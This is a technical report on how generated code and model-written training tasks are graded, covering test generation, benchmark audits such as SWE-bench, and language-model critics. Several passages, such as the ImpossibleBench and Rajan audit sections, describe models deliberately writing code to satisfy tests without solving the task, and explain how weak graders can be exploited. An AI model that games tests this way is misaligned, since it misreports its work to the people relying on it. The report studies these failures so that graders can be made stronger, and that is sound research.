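# Checking generated code and generated tasks with language-model critics and execution feedback

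## What is being graded, and the two ways a grade can be wrong

Language models write programs, and they also write the programming exercises, simulated environments, and tests used to train other language models. Much of this output contains errors, so developers filter it before they use it. They run the program and look at the errors and test results, ask a second model for a verdict, or have the model that wrote the program judge its own work. A grader is any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects a program or a task. Many research papers call a grader a "verifier".

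Because graders make mistakes, some developers still check the material themselves. In *GENSIM*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write simulated robot tasks and warned that such tasks "can require some manual filtering" before anyone trains a robot on them. Whether people still need to do this depends on what a grader can establish.

People who say a generated program "works" often conflate three questions: whether the program runs, whether it does what the task requires, and whether the task is sound, meaning that a solver can meet its requirements and deserves a reward for doing so. A program can crash on a sound task, or finish and print the wrong number. It can also pass every test of a task whose tests are mistaken. Running a program shows whether it runs on the inputs tried. Tests help show whether it does what the task requires, but only if the task is sound, and a pass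 or a fail does not by itself show whether the task is sound.

### The parts of a task

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide, defines a task as "a single test with defined inputs and success criteria". For training, it helps to define a task more concretely as a statement, which tells the solver what to do; an environment, which is the files, software or simulated scene in which the program runs; a grader; and usually a reference solution. Developers know or assume that the reference solution is correct, and use it to check that the task is solvable and that its tests pass. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the same four parts for Terminal-Bench, a standard benchmark of command-line work. There the environment is a container, an isolated computer system that starts from the same state every time. In many collections, the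 solver sees the statement and the environment but not the tests that decide the grade, which are then called hidden tests.

Each part of a task may be written by a person or a model, and a generated task is one whose statement, environment or grader came from a model. In SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, the material comes from software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* The statement is an issue, such as a bug report, the environment is a snapshot of the project's code, and the hidden tests and reference solution come from the change that resolved the issue. By contrast, Pan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Task*, had a model write all four parts while working inside a container, and collected about 15,000 tasks this way.

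An invented example shows how each part can fail while the others are correct. The statement reads: "The file orders.csv has one order per row, with a customer's name and an amount. Write totals.py, which prints each customer's name and total, largest total first." The environment is a container with Python and the file. The grader runs the script and compares the printed lines with the expected lines. The reference solution is a ten-line script.

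If the statement omits the words "largest total first", the grader rejects a program that prints the customers alphabetically, even though the program does everything the statement requires. Even with a complete statement, every program fails, including correct ones, if a faulty build step never copied orders.csv into the container. The grader can also be too loose. If it compares only the first line, a script that prints only the biggest customer passes. A grader that rejects "40.0" because the expected line has "40.00" is too strict.

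A bug in the reference solution can be less obvious. Suppose the script skips refunds, which appear in the file as negative amounts. A sound grader rejects the script, and the developers throw away a sound task. But if they produced the expected lines by running that same script, the grader has the same bug, so it fails correct programs and passes ones that also skip refunds. *X-Coder* (2026), which generated contest-programming tasks along with their solutions and tests, avoided relying on a single script by taking the most common output among several model-written solutions as the right one for each test input. With eight solutions, 5.27% of the outputs chosen this way were wrong when checked against a verified dataset.

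The usual safeguard is to run the reference solution through the grader. *SkillsBench* (2026) admits a task only if its reference solution passes completely. *TerminalWorld* (2026) adds a second trial, in which no solution runs and every test must fail. In the orders example, these two trials would expose the missing file. They would not expose the comparison that stops after one line, because the reference solution passes it and an empty container fails it. They also would not expose the missing words in the statement, because the reference script already sorts its output.

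The first trial in *TerminalWorld* shows that the tests accept one correct solution. Another solver may write a different correct solution that the tests reject, so *TerminalWorld* overstates the result when it presents the trial as preventing overly rigid tests from rejecting correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues are more careful about SWE-Gym, where the reference fix must pass and the original code must fail. They say this check establishes that a solver can obtain the reward, but not that every correct fix obtains it or that wrong fixes do not.

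### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a wrong program or defective task that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a correct program or sound task that it rejects.

SWE-Gym contains real cases of both kinds of error. One of its tasks comes from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. The issue reports that removing a nonexistent permission raises no error, although Amazon's service raises one. The hidden test also requires an exact error message that the issue doesn't mention, so a fix with any other wording fails. The model Zhang and colleagues used solved this task in none of eight attempts, then in seven of eight after they added one sentence with the message. Their example of a false positive is a patch to pandas, a data-analysis library, that passes every original test but ignores one of a function's options.

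Such cases are common in that collection. Among the 2,001 tasks whose tests they judged, 55% had a test that rejects correct fixes, although all of these tasks had passed the reference-solution check. On tasks that survived their audit, 26% of the distinct patches that passed were wrong. Two families of language models made these judgments, and the researchers counted an error only if they could reproduce it by running code. The 26% could be too high or too low. Two of the researchers rechecked 15 of the supposedly wrong patches by hand, and one agreed that 10 were wrong, while the other agreed on 12. Another 37% of the passing patches remained undetermined, and some of those are presumably wrong too.

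Papers use "false positive" in different ways. In work on finding bugs, a "positive" is often a reported bug, so a "false positive" is a false alarm about good code. Pan and colleagues appear to mean this when they write that a model judging isolated code produced "false positives and missed issues". *X-Coder* uses the phrase for the 5.27% of its test outputs that are wrongly labelled. These are faults in a grader, and they can lead it to accept a wrong program or reject a correct one. In this report, a positive is always an acceptance, so a false alarm about a correct program is a false negative.

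*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces grading errors to four sources: wrong or incomplete reference answers, the step that extracts an answer from the model's output, the checker itself, and any access that lets the model under training tamper with the checker. It concludes that whether a grader's errors are mainly accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones depends on what the grader checks and who built it. Rules that compare a final answer with an answer key err mostly by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. Language models acting as judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers.

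An average error rate can also hide how the errors are spread. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined graders that language models had written for other models' tasks. Depending on the model, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from graders that rejected every attempt at their task, so the problem was mostly useless graders rather than slight strictness in all of them. Such graders are at least easy to notice. Anthropic advises developers that when a strong model fails every one of many attempts at a task, it is more likely that the task is broken than that the model is incapable.

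### Why a good grader can pass mostly wrong programs

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong programs that the grader accepts. People easily confuse it with the share of accepted programs that are wrong, and the two can be very different.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 200 are correct, and the grader accepts 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It accepts 190 correct programs and 80 wrong ones, so about 30% of the programs that pass are wrong, even though the false-positive rate is only 10%. If the tasks are harder and only 50 of the 1,000 programs are correct, the same grader accepts on average 47.5 correct programs and 95 wrong ones, so two thirds of the programs that pass are wrong.

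| Correct programs among 1,000 | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong share of all accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 760 | 20 | 3% |
| 200 | 190 | 80 | 30% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 95 | 67% |

*Odds Law* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to give the general rule. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a program is correct by a fixed factor, which is the grader's acceptance rate for correct programs divided by its acceptance rate for wrong ones. Here the factor is 95/10, or 9.5, so odds of 1 to 4 become 9.5 to 4, and odds of 1 to 19 become 1 to 2.

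The factor also shows which improvements to a grader would help most. Accepting all correct programs instead of 95% would raise it only from 9.5 to 10. Cutting the acceptance of wrong programs from 10% to 1% would raise it to 95, and the wrong share in the hardest batch would fall from two thirds to one sixth. Running the same grader a second time does not multiply the odds by this factor again, because a fixed set of tests normally returns the same verdict on the same program. A language-model grader's answers may vary, but repeated calls on one program are still not independent, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out.

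The grader can still be useful on hard tasks. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measures a grader's benefit as its precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, minus the share that was correct before grading. In the hardest batch, that is 33% minus 5%, a gain of 28 percentage points. High precision is not enough, though, because a very strict grader may reject every program. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* considers someone who generates several programs and submits a random accepted one. It calculates their chance of success as the chance that the grader accepts at least one program, multiplied by the grader's precision.

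The example simplifies by assuming the same false-positive rate for all tasks. Under that assumption, the share of accepted programs that are wrong would fall steeply as tasks became easier. Zhang and colleagues found no such drop. Wrong patches made up between 19% and 36% of the passing ones at every level of difficulty they measured. Test quality apparently varies between tasks, so a developer cannot work out the share of wrong programs from difficulty alone. The same arithmetic applies to generated tasks. If few of them are sound, many of those that pass a filter will be defective, even if the filter's error rate is fairly low.

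### Two uses of a grade in training

The simpler use is filtering. Developers collect many attempts at a set of tasks, keep those that the grader accepts, and train a model to imitate them. Pan and colleagues drew 14,040 attempts from a large model on their generated tasks, and 5,004 passed all the tests. A language model then reviewed these and removed attempts that had benefited from leaked solutions or were too short to learn from, which left 3,221. Training a smaller model on those examples raised the share of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks it solved from 4.1% to 31.8%. In filtering, a false positive adds a wrong program to the training examples. A false negative discards a good example, which matters little unless such losses remove an entire kind of task from the training set.

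The other use is reinforcement learning. The model makes attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded attempts more likely. In the older reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate model that had learned people's preferences supplied the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a version that replaces this separate model with a grader. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates it with a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number. Three tests check that the function returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. The reward is 1 if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise. False positives can arise easily here, because a function that returns 55 for every input above 1 also receives the full reward.

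Many developers train models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model attempts the same task several times, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it. If all the attempts receive the same grade, the model learns nothing from that task.

A grader that rejects everything therefore wastes computing time under GRPO but does not train the model toward wrong code. A false positive does more damage because, as Gupta and Joshi note, GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts. If seven of eight attempts at the Fibonacci function crash and the grader accepts the eighth, which returns 55 for every large input, training makes the eighth more likely.

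## Execution checks, and the wrong programs that pass them

An execution check means running a program and examining its errors, outputs or test results. Some of these checks establish much more about the program than others, so they are best ordered from weakest to strongest.

The weakest check is whether the code parses, meaning that the programming language's own software can read it as a program. Parsing does not run the code. It catches a missing bracket, but in Python it does not catch a misspelled name, because Python looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it. The next check is to run the program from start to finish. If no error appears, the lines that ran did not fail on that input and machine. A version of totals.py that prints nothing would pass this check. A stronger check compares the program's outputs with expected outputs on chosen inputs, which is what most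 people mean by a test. Contest problems usually add a time limit, because a correct method can still be far too slow. When the program is a change to software that already works, developers also rerun the existing tests to find regressions, which are things that used to work and no longer do.

A program can pass all of these checks and still contain an elementary mistake. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a model-written patch to the algebra library SymPy that catches errors of type SympifyError, a name the file never defines. Python looks up that name only if an error occurs at that point, so the patch passes as long as no test causes one.

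### A wrong function that passes three tests

HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short Python exercises. One of them asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, show a wrong answer that ChatGPT wrote. Reduced to its essentials, it does this:

```
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
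    return list(set(shared))
```

The second line finds the common elements and sorts them. The third turns the sorted list into a set, a Python collection with no guaranteed order, and then back into a list. The function passes the benchmark's tests, including the first three in this table, but fails on the fourth input.

| Inputs | Correct result | Function's result |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [] | [] | [] |
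| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The first three results are right by luck. In a small set, standard Python places a whole number according to its remainder after division by eight, so the numbers 0 to 7 come out in ascending order, but 8 has remainder 0 and comes out first. A thousand more tests that used only the numbers 0 to 7 would all pass. Passing a set of tests shows that the program is right on those inputs. The tests can catch this mistake only if they include an input that exposes it, and the number of tests is a poor guide to whether they do.

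### Tests made from a trusted solution

A test needs an input and an expected output. If developers have a solution they trust, they can easily get the expected output by running the solution on the input and recording what it prints. The remaining work is to find inputs that expose mistakes.

EvalPlus, which Liu and colleagues built in 2023, was an early attempt to generate test inputs automatically. It gave ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing tests and asked for difficult inputs. Querying the model for every input would have been slow and expensive, so EvalPlus then produced many more through small mutations, such as changing a number by one or removing, repeating or replacing an item in a list. It discarded inputs that violated the exercise's stated conditions, such as "n must be greater than zero". It then ran the reference solution and the program under test on each remaining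 input and compared the results.

This raised the average number of tests per HumanEval exercise from 9.6 to 764.1. Among 26 language models, the largest drop in the chance that at least one of k attempts passed ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the old tests now scored better. Liu and colleagues also found errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions. Most of the new tests were redundant, since a selection averaging 16 per exercise was almost as effective as the full set.

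Small mutations work less well for programming contests, where a wrong program often gives correct answers too slowly. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, give the example of adding up the distances from every point in a tree to the root. A naive program walks each path separately. Random trees tend to be shallow, so it finishes in time on almost any random input. It becomes slow when the tree is one long chain, so someone has to think of testing that case.

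Their pipeline, which produced a collection called HardTests, makes inputs in up to three ways for each problem:

- GPT-4o writes ten small inputs directly, in the style of the examples in the problem.
- It writes a program that generates random inputs within the permitted ranges, and the pipeline runs that program 20 times. If the answers fall into categories such as "yes" and "no", it writes one generator for each category instead, so that the tests do not all have the same answer.
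- It describes several flawed solutions, works out when they would fail or run out of time, and writes generators for those situations.

GPT-4o also writes a validator, a function that discards inputs breaking the problem's rules. To get the expected outputs, the pipeline runs up to eight solutions written by people. If two of them give the same output on more than 90% of the inputs, their shared outputs become the expected ones. About a quarter of the problems have more than one acceptable output, such as a set that can be listed in any order, and for these GPT-4o also writes a comparison function. The collection has 26,600 problems and cost about $0.23 per problem.

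To evaluate the tests, He and colleagues needed to know which programs were correct. They submitted model-written programs for 600 problems to the contest site Codeforces, and ran those for another 653 problems on official tests from a second site, AtCoder. For programs written by people, they used existing Codeforces verdicts. The next table compares HardTests with TACO, an older collection, by precision and by recall, which is the share of correct programs that the tests accept.

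| Author of the programs | TACO: precision, recall | HardTests: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61%, 79% | 79%, 92% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70%, 79% | 82%, 95% |
| GPT-4o | 88%, 75% | 93%, 96% |
| People | 81%, 81% | 79%, 93% |

HardTests is much more precise than TACO on programs from the weakest model, but slightly less precise on programs written by people. He et al. attribute this to slow programs, which HardTests is better at catching. About 30% of the wrong programs from models failed because they were too slow, compared with 15% of those from people. Precision also depends on the proportion of programs that are correct, as in the earlier example of 1,000 programs. On the hardest problems, HardTests accepted about 95% of the correct programs from both the small Qwen model and GPT-4o, but its precision was 56% for Qwen and 82% for GPT-4o.

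The inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly were by far the weakest. With only those inputs, precision for the small Qwen model averaged 42%, and 8% on the hardest problems. The random generators brought most of the improvement there, and the inputs aimed at flawed solutions added more.

He and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests as the reward and once with their own, HardTests. Before training, the model solved 38.5% of 105 new problems in a single attempt and 56.2% in at least one of ten. After training with TACO's tests, it solved 37.0% and 57.1%, and with HardTests, 39.4% and 64.8%. The single-attempt gain from HardTests over the untrained model is about one problem, which is too little to rely on. The ten-attempt advantage over TACO is eight problems and more persuasive, though it compares only two trained models.

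HardTests was less successful as a filter for training data. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on about 5,000 of its own attempts, choosing those that passed HardTests, those that failed, or a random mixture. All three versions solved fewer problems in one attempt than the original model. The version trained on passing attempts did best, solving 36.0%, compared with 34.0% for failing attempts and 32.8% for the random mixture. It reached 60.0% when given ten attempts.

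Ye, Liu and colleagues, in *Themis*, use a similar method with a different last step. A model turns the problem's rules into a validator, then writes a generator for ordinary, extreme and complicated inputs. A reference solution supplies the outputs. Running hundreds of tests on every attempt takes a lot of compute in reinforcement learning, so Themis reduces the number of tests. Models of different sizes write wrong solutions, imitating programmers of different skill, and the system keeps the tests that catch them, along with some of the longest and shortest inputs. This leaves about 20 tests per problem, a fifth of the original number.

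When the strongest model wrote the tests, the full set caught 95.6% of the wrong programs and the reduced set 94.7%, compared with 89.3% for TACO's original tests. These figures measure only the share of wrong programs rejected, so a grader that rejected everything would score 100%, and they are not comparable with the figures for HardTests. The wrong programs also came from the same procedure that Themis uses to select its tests, which probably favours the reduced set.

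In reinforcement learning, the Themis tests gave small gains over TACO's. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model solved 15.9% of the problems in the LiveCodeBench benchmark before training, 18.7% after training with TACO's tests and 20.1% after training with the Themis tests. Ye and colleagues also trained on 10,000 tasks from KodCode, a collection whose exercises, solutions and tests are all model-generated. Rewards rose quickly towards 1. Since GRPO learns only from differences in reward between attempts at the same task, the model hardly changed, and its average over several benchmarks fell from 57.2% to 56.7%. The researchers blame weak tests that accepted wrong programs, but easy tasks would also make rewards rise quickly. Removing both the easy tasks and those with few tests raised the average to 57.7%, which doesn't separate the two explanations. Adding Themis tests to the remaining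 tasks raised it further, to 58.8%, which is better evidence that the tests mattered.

### Tests with nothing to check them against

EvalPlus, HardTests and Themis all use models to write tests, but they take the expected outputs from a correct program. Where no such program exists, the model must work out the expected output itself, or several model-written solutions must vote on it, as in *X-Coder*. Any mistake in the expected output then goes directly into the grader.

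In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often model-written tests for software projects reject a correct program. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 known wrong patches, had it write tests to reject them, and then ran each test on the reference fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference fix. Without this check, a developer would have added those faulty tests to the project. Rajan examined six of the failures more closely and found ordinary bugs in the tests, such as importing from the wrong place or asserting the opposite of what the documentation promises.

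Running a test on the reference fix removes these, but it does not show that the test can reject a wrong program. In later runs, Rajan discarded every test that failed on the reference, asked a model which of the remaining tests would reject the wrong patch they targeted, and ran them to check. Of the 42 tests that the model said would reject their patch and that gave a conclusive result when run, 16 passed on both the reference and the wrong patch. A new test therefore needs to be run on both a program known to be right and a program known to be wrong.

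Models also have trouble choosing test inputs. *TestCase-Eval*, the benchmark in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), measures how often a model can write a test that exposes a particular wrong program. The best model it lists did so 43.8% of the time. It exposed 52% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 21% of those that were too slow, the same weakness that HardTests has to work around. Newer models may well do better.

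### What the admission check for a repository leaves open

SWE-bench is the best-known set of tasks built from whole software projects. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, and each requires a patch that resolves a reported issue. Most audits use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that passed screening by human developers.

As in SWE-Gym, the tests come from the pull request, the developers' code change that resolved the issue. They fall into two groups, and a solver's patch has to pass both. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference fix, so they should show whether the issue is resolved. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix and guard against regressions.

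A task enters the collection if its tests behave this way. SWE-Gym uses the same check, and the limits that Zhang and colleagues pointed out there also apply here, because the check runs the tests on only two versions of the program.

The tests may not cover the issue at all. A pull request often contains several changes. Rajan found two tasks in one training collection whose tests covered only unrelated work from the same pull request, and a patch that ignored the issue received the full reward. Both tasks had a proper reference fix, and their tests gave different results on the old and new code.

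A benchmark can also run too few of a project's existing tests. When SWE-bench grades a patch, it runs only the test files that the developers changed in the pull request. Wang and colleagues took patches from three coding systems that had passed on SWE-bench Verified and ran all the tests that the developers had written for each project. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed. One changed how the web framework Django encodes session data, and the existing function for decoding the old format no longer worked with it.

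SWE-bench also had faults in its parser, which searches the test log for each test's name and outcome. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found that the parser went wrong when a log entry ran over two lines, and that it sometimes mistook a descriptive message for a test name. These errors affected the test lists of more than half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Correcting the parser exposed 79 wrong patches there that the benchmark had counted as passing.

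### How many accepted patches are wrong

Several research groups have tried to measure how many wrong patches get through. Their answers differ widely, mostly because they looked in different ways.

Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o find where new tests belonged in a project and write them. When a submitted patch and the reference fix gave different results, two of the researchers examined the case. In one example, from the charting library seaborn, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data in either of two columns, but the original test had gaps in both columns at once. A patch that crashed when only one column had a gap passed that test. The study found 36 tasks with insufficient tests. Those tests and the parser errors had led the benchmarks to count 345 wrong patches as correct.

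*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same first author, searched much harder. It first had GPT-5 write tests for each issue, and these newly rejected at least one patch in 190 tasks. GPT-5 then added tests for any affected lines that the first ones did not reach. Reaching a line does not show that it does the right thing, and the added tests raised the number of tasks only to 198. Next, GPT-5 wrote altered versions of the reference fix that contained subtle mistakes but passed the original tests, and then wrote tests to catch them. This raised the number to 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

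The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed. The patches came from the 30 highest-ranked coding systems at the end of 2025. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it to fifth place. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches.

Whether the full 19.8% were wrong depends on whether the new tests are accurate. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that in 53 of them the new tests required details specific to the reference fix, so they corrected those tests. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but that is the share of tasks affected, not the share of correct patches rejected. Excluding those 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches, about 15%.

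Some of the remaining cases are also debatable. In the paper's main example, developers asked for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program, and 25 patches failed because they did not first convert the password to text, which matters only if someone sets a password that is a number. The request, as the paper summarises it, does not mention this case. Yu and colleagues also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

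Wang and colleagues were more cautious about calling a patch wrong. Their tool, PatchDiff, prompts a model with the submitted patch and the reference fix to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It runs each test 20 times with each patch and discards tests whose results vary by chance. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, often because the issue did not specify the expected behaviour.

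One of the 22 was meant to fix a bug in SymPy, which in one mode reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The patch turned off the error in that mode, so SymPy then accepted real imaginary coordinates too. Extrapolating from this sample, the researchers estimate that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the systems' scores by a little over six percentage points. If many of the undecided patches were also wrong, the true figure would be higher.

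Rajan looked for tasks whose tests would accept a deliberately wrong patch, rather than counting wrong patches among ordinary submissions. For each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the tests and the beginning of the reference fix, and told it to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then ran the patches and compared each one that passed with the reference fix, first line by line and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs.

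Eleven of the 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference. In R2E-Gym, a training collection, between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks did. An earlier version of the audit gave 28.6% for SWE-bench Verified, but in three of the 14 tasks it counted, the model had been asked to cheat and had instead written the correct fix. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, still cites a range of 25% to 28.5% for the two collections.

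The rate also depends on which model is attacking. For an average of 57.8% of the same tasks, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced an accepted patch that behaved differently. The figure was 32.0% if the model did not see the reference fix. But a patch that behaves differently is not always wrong. If we count only differences on inputs that the issue describes, the rates fall to 8.2% for the older model and 21.8% for the newer one. All 49 tasks come from two projects, so none of these numbers is a good estimate for the whole benchmark.

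The audit also covered data that developers had already used to train a model. The SWE-smith project had released 5,016 attempts, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of them with the reference fixes. In 19.4%, the patch gave a different answer from the reference fix on a case that the issue described. A reviewing model classified most of these differences as harmless and 6.9% of the 873 patches as wrong. After a second review, the estimate of wrong patches ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled any of the patches. In 15 of the cases classified as harmless, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did.

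| Audit | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Passing patches from three systems that failed the project's other tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Passing patches from the same systems, estimated share wrong | 11% |
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-ABS | Passing patches from 30 systems that stronger tests rejected | 19.8% |
| Rajan | Passing attempts in SWE-smith's training data that a model judged wrong | 6.9% |
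| Rajan | Tasks that accepted a differently behaving patch from an attacking model | 22.4% or 57.8% |

The last row is a share of tasks, whereas the other rows are shares of accepted patches. A task may accept a wrong patch that no ordinary solver would write, so the share of vulnerable tasks can be far higher than the share of accepted patches that are wrong. The definition of "wrong" can affect the figure even more. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, Rajan confirmed 12 wrong patches among 1,344 passing ones (0.9%), after requiring a difference in behaviour on a stated requirement and agreement from three model reviews. Another audit, TestJack, used different attempts and a looser rule, and rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. Rajan's figure is a lower bound, and the true rate could lie almost anywhere between the two.

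A noticeable share of accepted patches seems to be wrong, even in carefully maintained benchmarks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in an earlier benchmark. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks in the new version and found that 23 still accepted a wrong patch.

Graders of scientific work did better. In Terminal-Bench-Science, where solvers produce results such as fitted parameters or reconstructed images, an attacking agent passed none of the 61 tasks it completed. Rajan added a simple check for these graders that needs no language model. It corrupts the reference solution's output in a known way, such as by adding noise or shuffling the rows, and submits the result to the grader. Five of 40 graders accepted something clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward to a table with its locations missing.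 The attacks had found none of these five faults, probably because an attacker looks for an easy way to pass, and a slightly wrong scientific result is not much easier to produce than a right one.

### Accidental passes and deliberate ones

Most of the wrong patches that ordinary solvers submitted look like honest attempts. Zhang uses the term "natural false positives" for honest attempts that are wrong but pass the tests. They are common wherever tests are few. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises that developers use for training, averages 3.1 tests per task, while the extended version from the EvalPlus project averages 105.4. These errors also persist because the same wrong program passes the same tests every time a model submits it.

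A model can also exploit the tests deliberately, by writing code meant to satisfy them rather than the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this by altering the tests of existing tasks so that they contradict the task statement. An honest solution then fails, so every pass is an exploit. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks altered in one way and 54% of those altered in another, but only 2.9% of the shorter LiveCodeBench tasks altered in the first way. The rates depended heavily on the instructions. Stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests. The models tested date from 2025, and the rates are weak evidence of how often models exploit tests when an honest solution is possible. *EvilGenie* (2025) also uses short programming tasks, but according to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) it focuses on how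 well language-model judges and held-out tests detect exploitation.

Test exploitation and accidental passes need different remedies. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, successful exploitation fell almost to zero, though the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Hiding tests does not prevent accidental passes. Solvers in SWE-bench normally do not see the tests that decide their grade, yet the wrong patches in SWE-ABS and the study of "solved issues" still passed.

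## Separate language-model critics

The SymPy patch that catches an undefined error type passed its tests because no test triggered the faulty line, but someone reading the patch could have noticed the undefined name. A critic is a language model, either called separately or trained separately, that reads a program and its task and returns a verdict. It needs no tests, so developers can also use it where nobody has written any.

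### What a critic reads and returns

A critic always receives the task statement and the program. Developers sometimes add an execution trace, a record of the program's run, such as its outputs, error messages and test results. The critic returns a verdict, usually with reasons and sometimes with a corrected program. Given a version of totals.py that skips refunds, it might reject the script, point to the line that drops negative amounts and supply a corrected version. A developer can check the verdict by running the original script on the input that supposedly fails or by running the corrected version.

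Critics also differ in how independent they are of the model that wrote the program. The simplest critic is a fresh call to the same model, which the Minecraft-playing agent Voyager uses to decide whether its programs succeeded. A fresh call does not include the reasoning that led to the program, so it may catch a mistake, but the model has the same training and is likely to misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Other developers use a different model or train one specifically to criticise code.

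A code comment saying "refunds handled correctly" may change a critic's verdict, but it has no effect on a test, which compares outputs. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes that the decisions of code judges depend on the model, the task format and the prompt design. They can also vary by chance. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) sent 3,341 review requests twice, and the verdict changed in only 2.6% of cases. But of 167 rejections of supposedly correct programs, 28 became acceptances the second time.

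A critic also differs from a numerical reward model, which returns a score without reasons. If a reward model gives a wrong program a high score, a developer can't tell from its output where to look.

### How developers train critics

To train a critic, developers need a way to score its critiques, and a false critique can sound as convincing as a true one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI used human rankings to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. A contractor first inserted a subtle bug into a program that ChatGPT had written and described the bug as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor was also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. The same contractor then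 ranked several critiques of the altered program, which was easier because they knew of one real bug and could see at once which critiques had found it. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well on that model.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) tested CriticGPT, a language model that critiques code. On code with errors that ChatGPT had made, contractors preferred the model-written critique to a human one in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also caught more of the bugs that had been inserted into programs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Its longer critiques covered more problems but included more invented bugs and trivial complaints. When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, they caught about as many bugs as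 CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. Reviewers who had its help outperformed those without it 60% of the time. But both main test sets consisted of programs with known bugs, so these results do not show how often CriticGPT would wrongly report bugs in a correct program.

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CTRL, a method for training a critic without human raters. The researchers first had the critic write critiques with test results in view, then fine-tuned it to produce the same critiques without seeing the results. In the reinforcement learning stage, one model writes a program, the critic comments on it, the first model revises it, and the researchers run tests on the revision. The critic's reward is 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise. This stage uses GRPO, which here compares several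 critiques of the same program.

The author model and the critic both started as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. On CodeContests, a collection of contest problems, the author model alone solved 7.88%. The next table shows the results of one round of criticism and revision, including how often revision repaired a wrong program and how often it broke a correct one, both as shares of all problems.

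| Critic | Repaired | Broken | Solved after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| After fine-tuning only | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
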